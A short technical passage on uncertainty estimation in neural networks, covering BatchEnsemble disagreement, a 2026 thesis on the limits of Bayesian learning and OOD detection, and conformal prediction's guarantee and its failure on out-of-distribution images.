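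Trying ten decay strengths takes 50 training runs for an ensemble of five networks, against ten for a single network. Some ensembles need less compute because their members share most of their weights. In BatchEnsemble, for example, each member multiplies the shared weights by its own small set of factors. Fredsgaard and Schmidt found that disagreement between BatchEnsemble members depended heavily on the factors' initial values. On familiar CIFAR-10 test images, the mutual information, which measures this disagreement, was 0.106 when the factors started as random signs but only 0.007 when they started close to 1. It was 0.086 for an ordinary ensemble.

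In the doctoral thesis *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, Huang (2026) says that Bayesian learning offers "empirical reliability", meaning that it often works but carries no guarantee. Huang writes that Bayesian networks fall short in practice because the prior or the model may not match the process that generated the data, and because large networks permit only approximate averaging. Huang also notes that better calibration on familiar inputs often makes OOD detection worse. The proposed remedy is to add a penalty for miscalibration, train the network to be uncertain on unlabelled images that include OOD ones, and have it decline to answer for some inputs. The network's uncertainty on OOD inputs therefore comes partly from training on examples of them, not from the Gaussian prior alone.

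Conformal prediction offers a formal guarantee and works with any trained classifier. The user sets aside some labelled examples and uses the probabilities the classifier assigns to their correct classes to choose a threshold. For each new input, the method returns every class whose probability is above that threshold. With a suitable threshold, this set contains the correct class for at least 90% of new inputs, on average. Huang notes that a poor model gives large and uninformative sets. The standard guarantee also requires the new inputs to come from the same source as the examples set aside. An image of a house number has no correct class among the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10, and if the classifier confidently calls it a lorry, the set may contain only "lorry".
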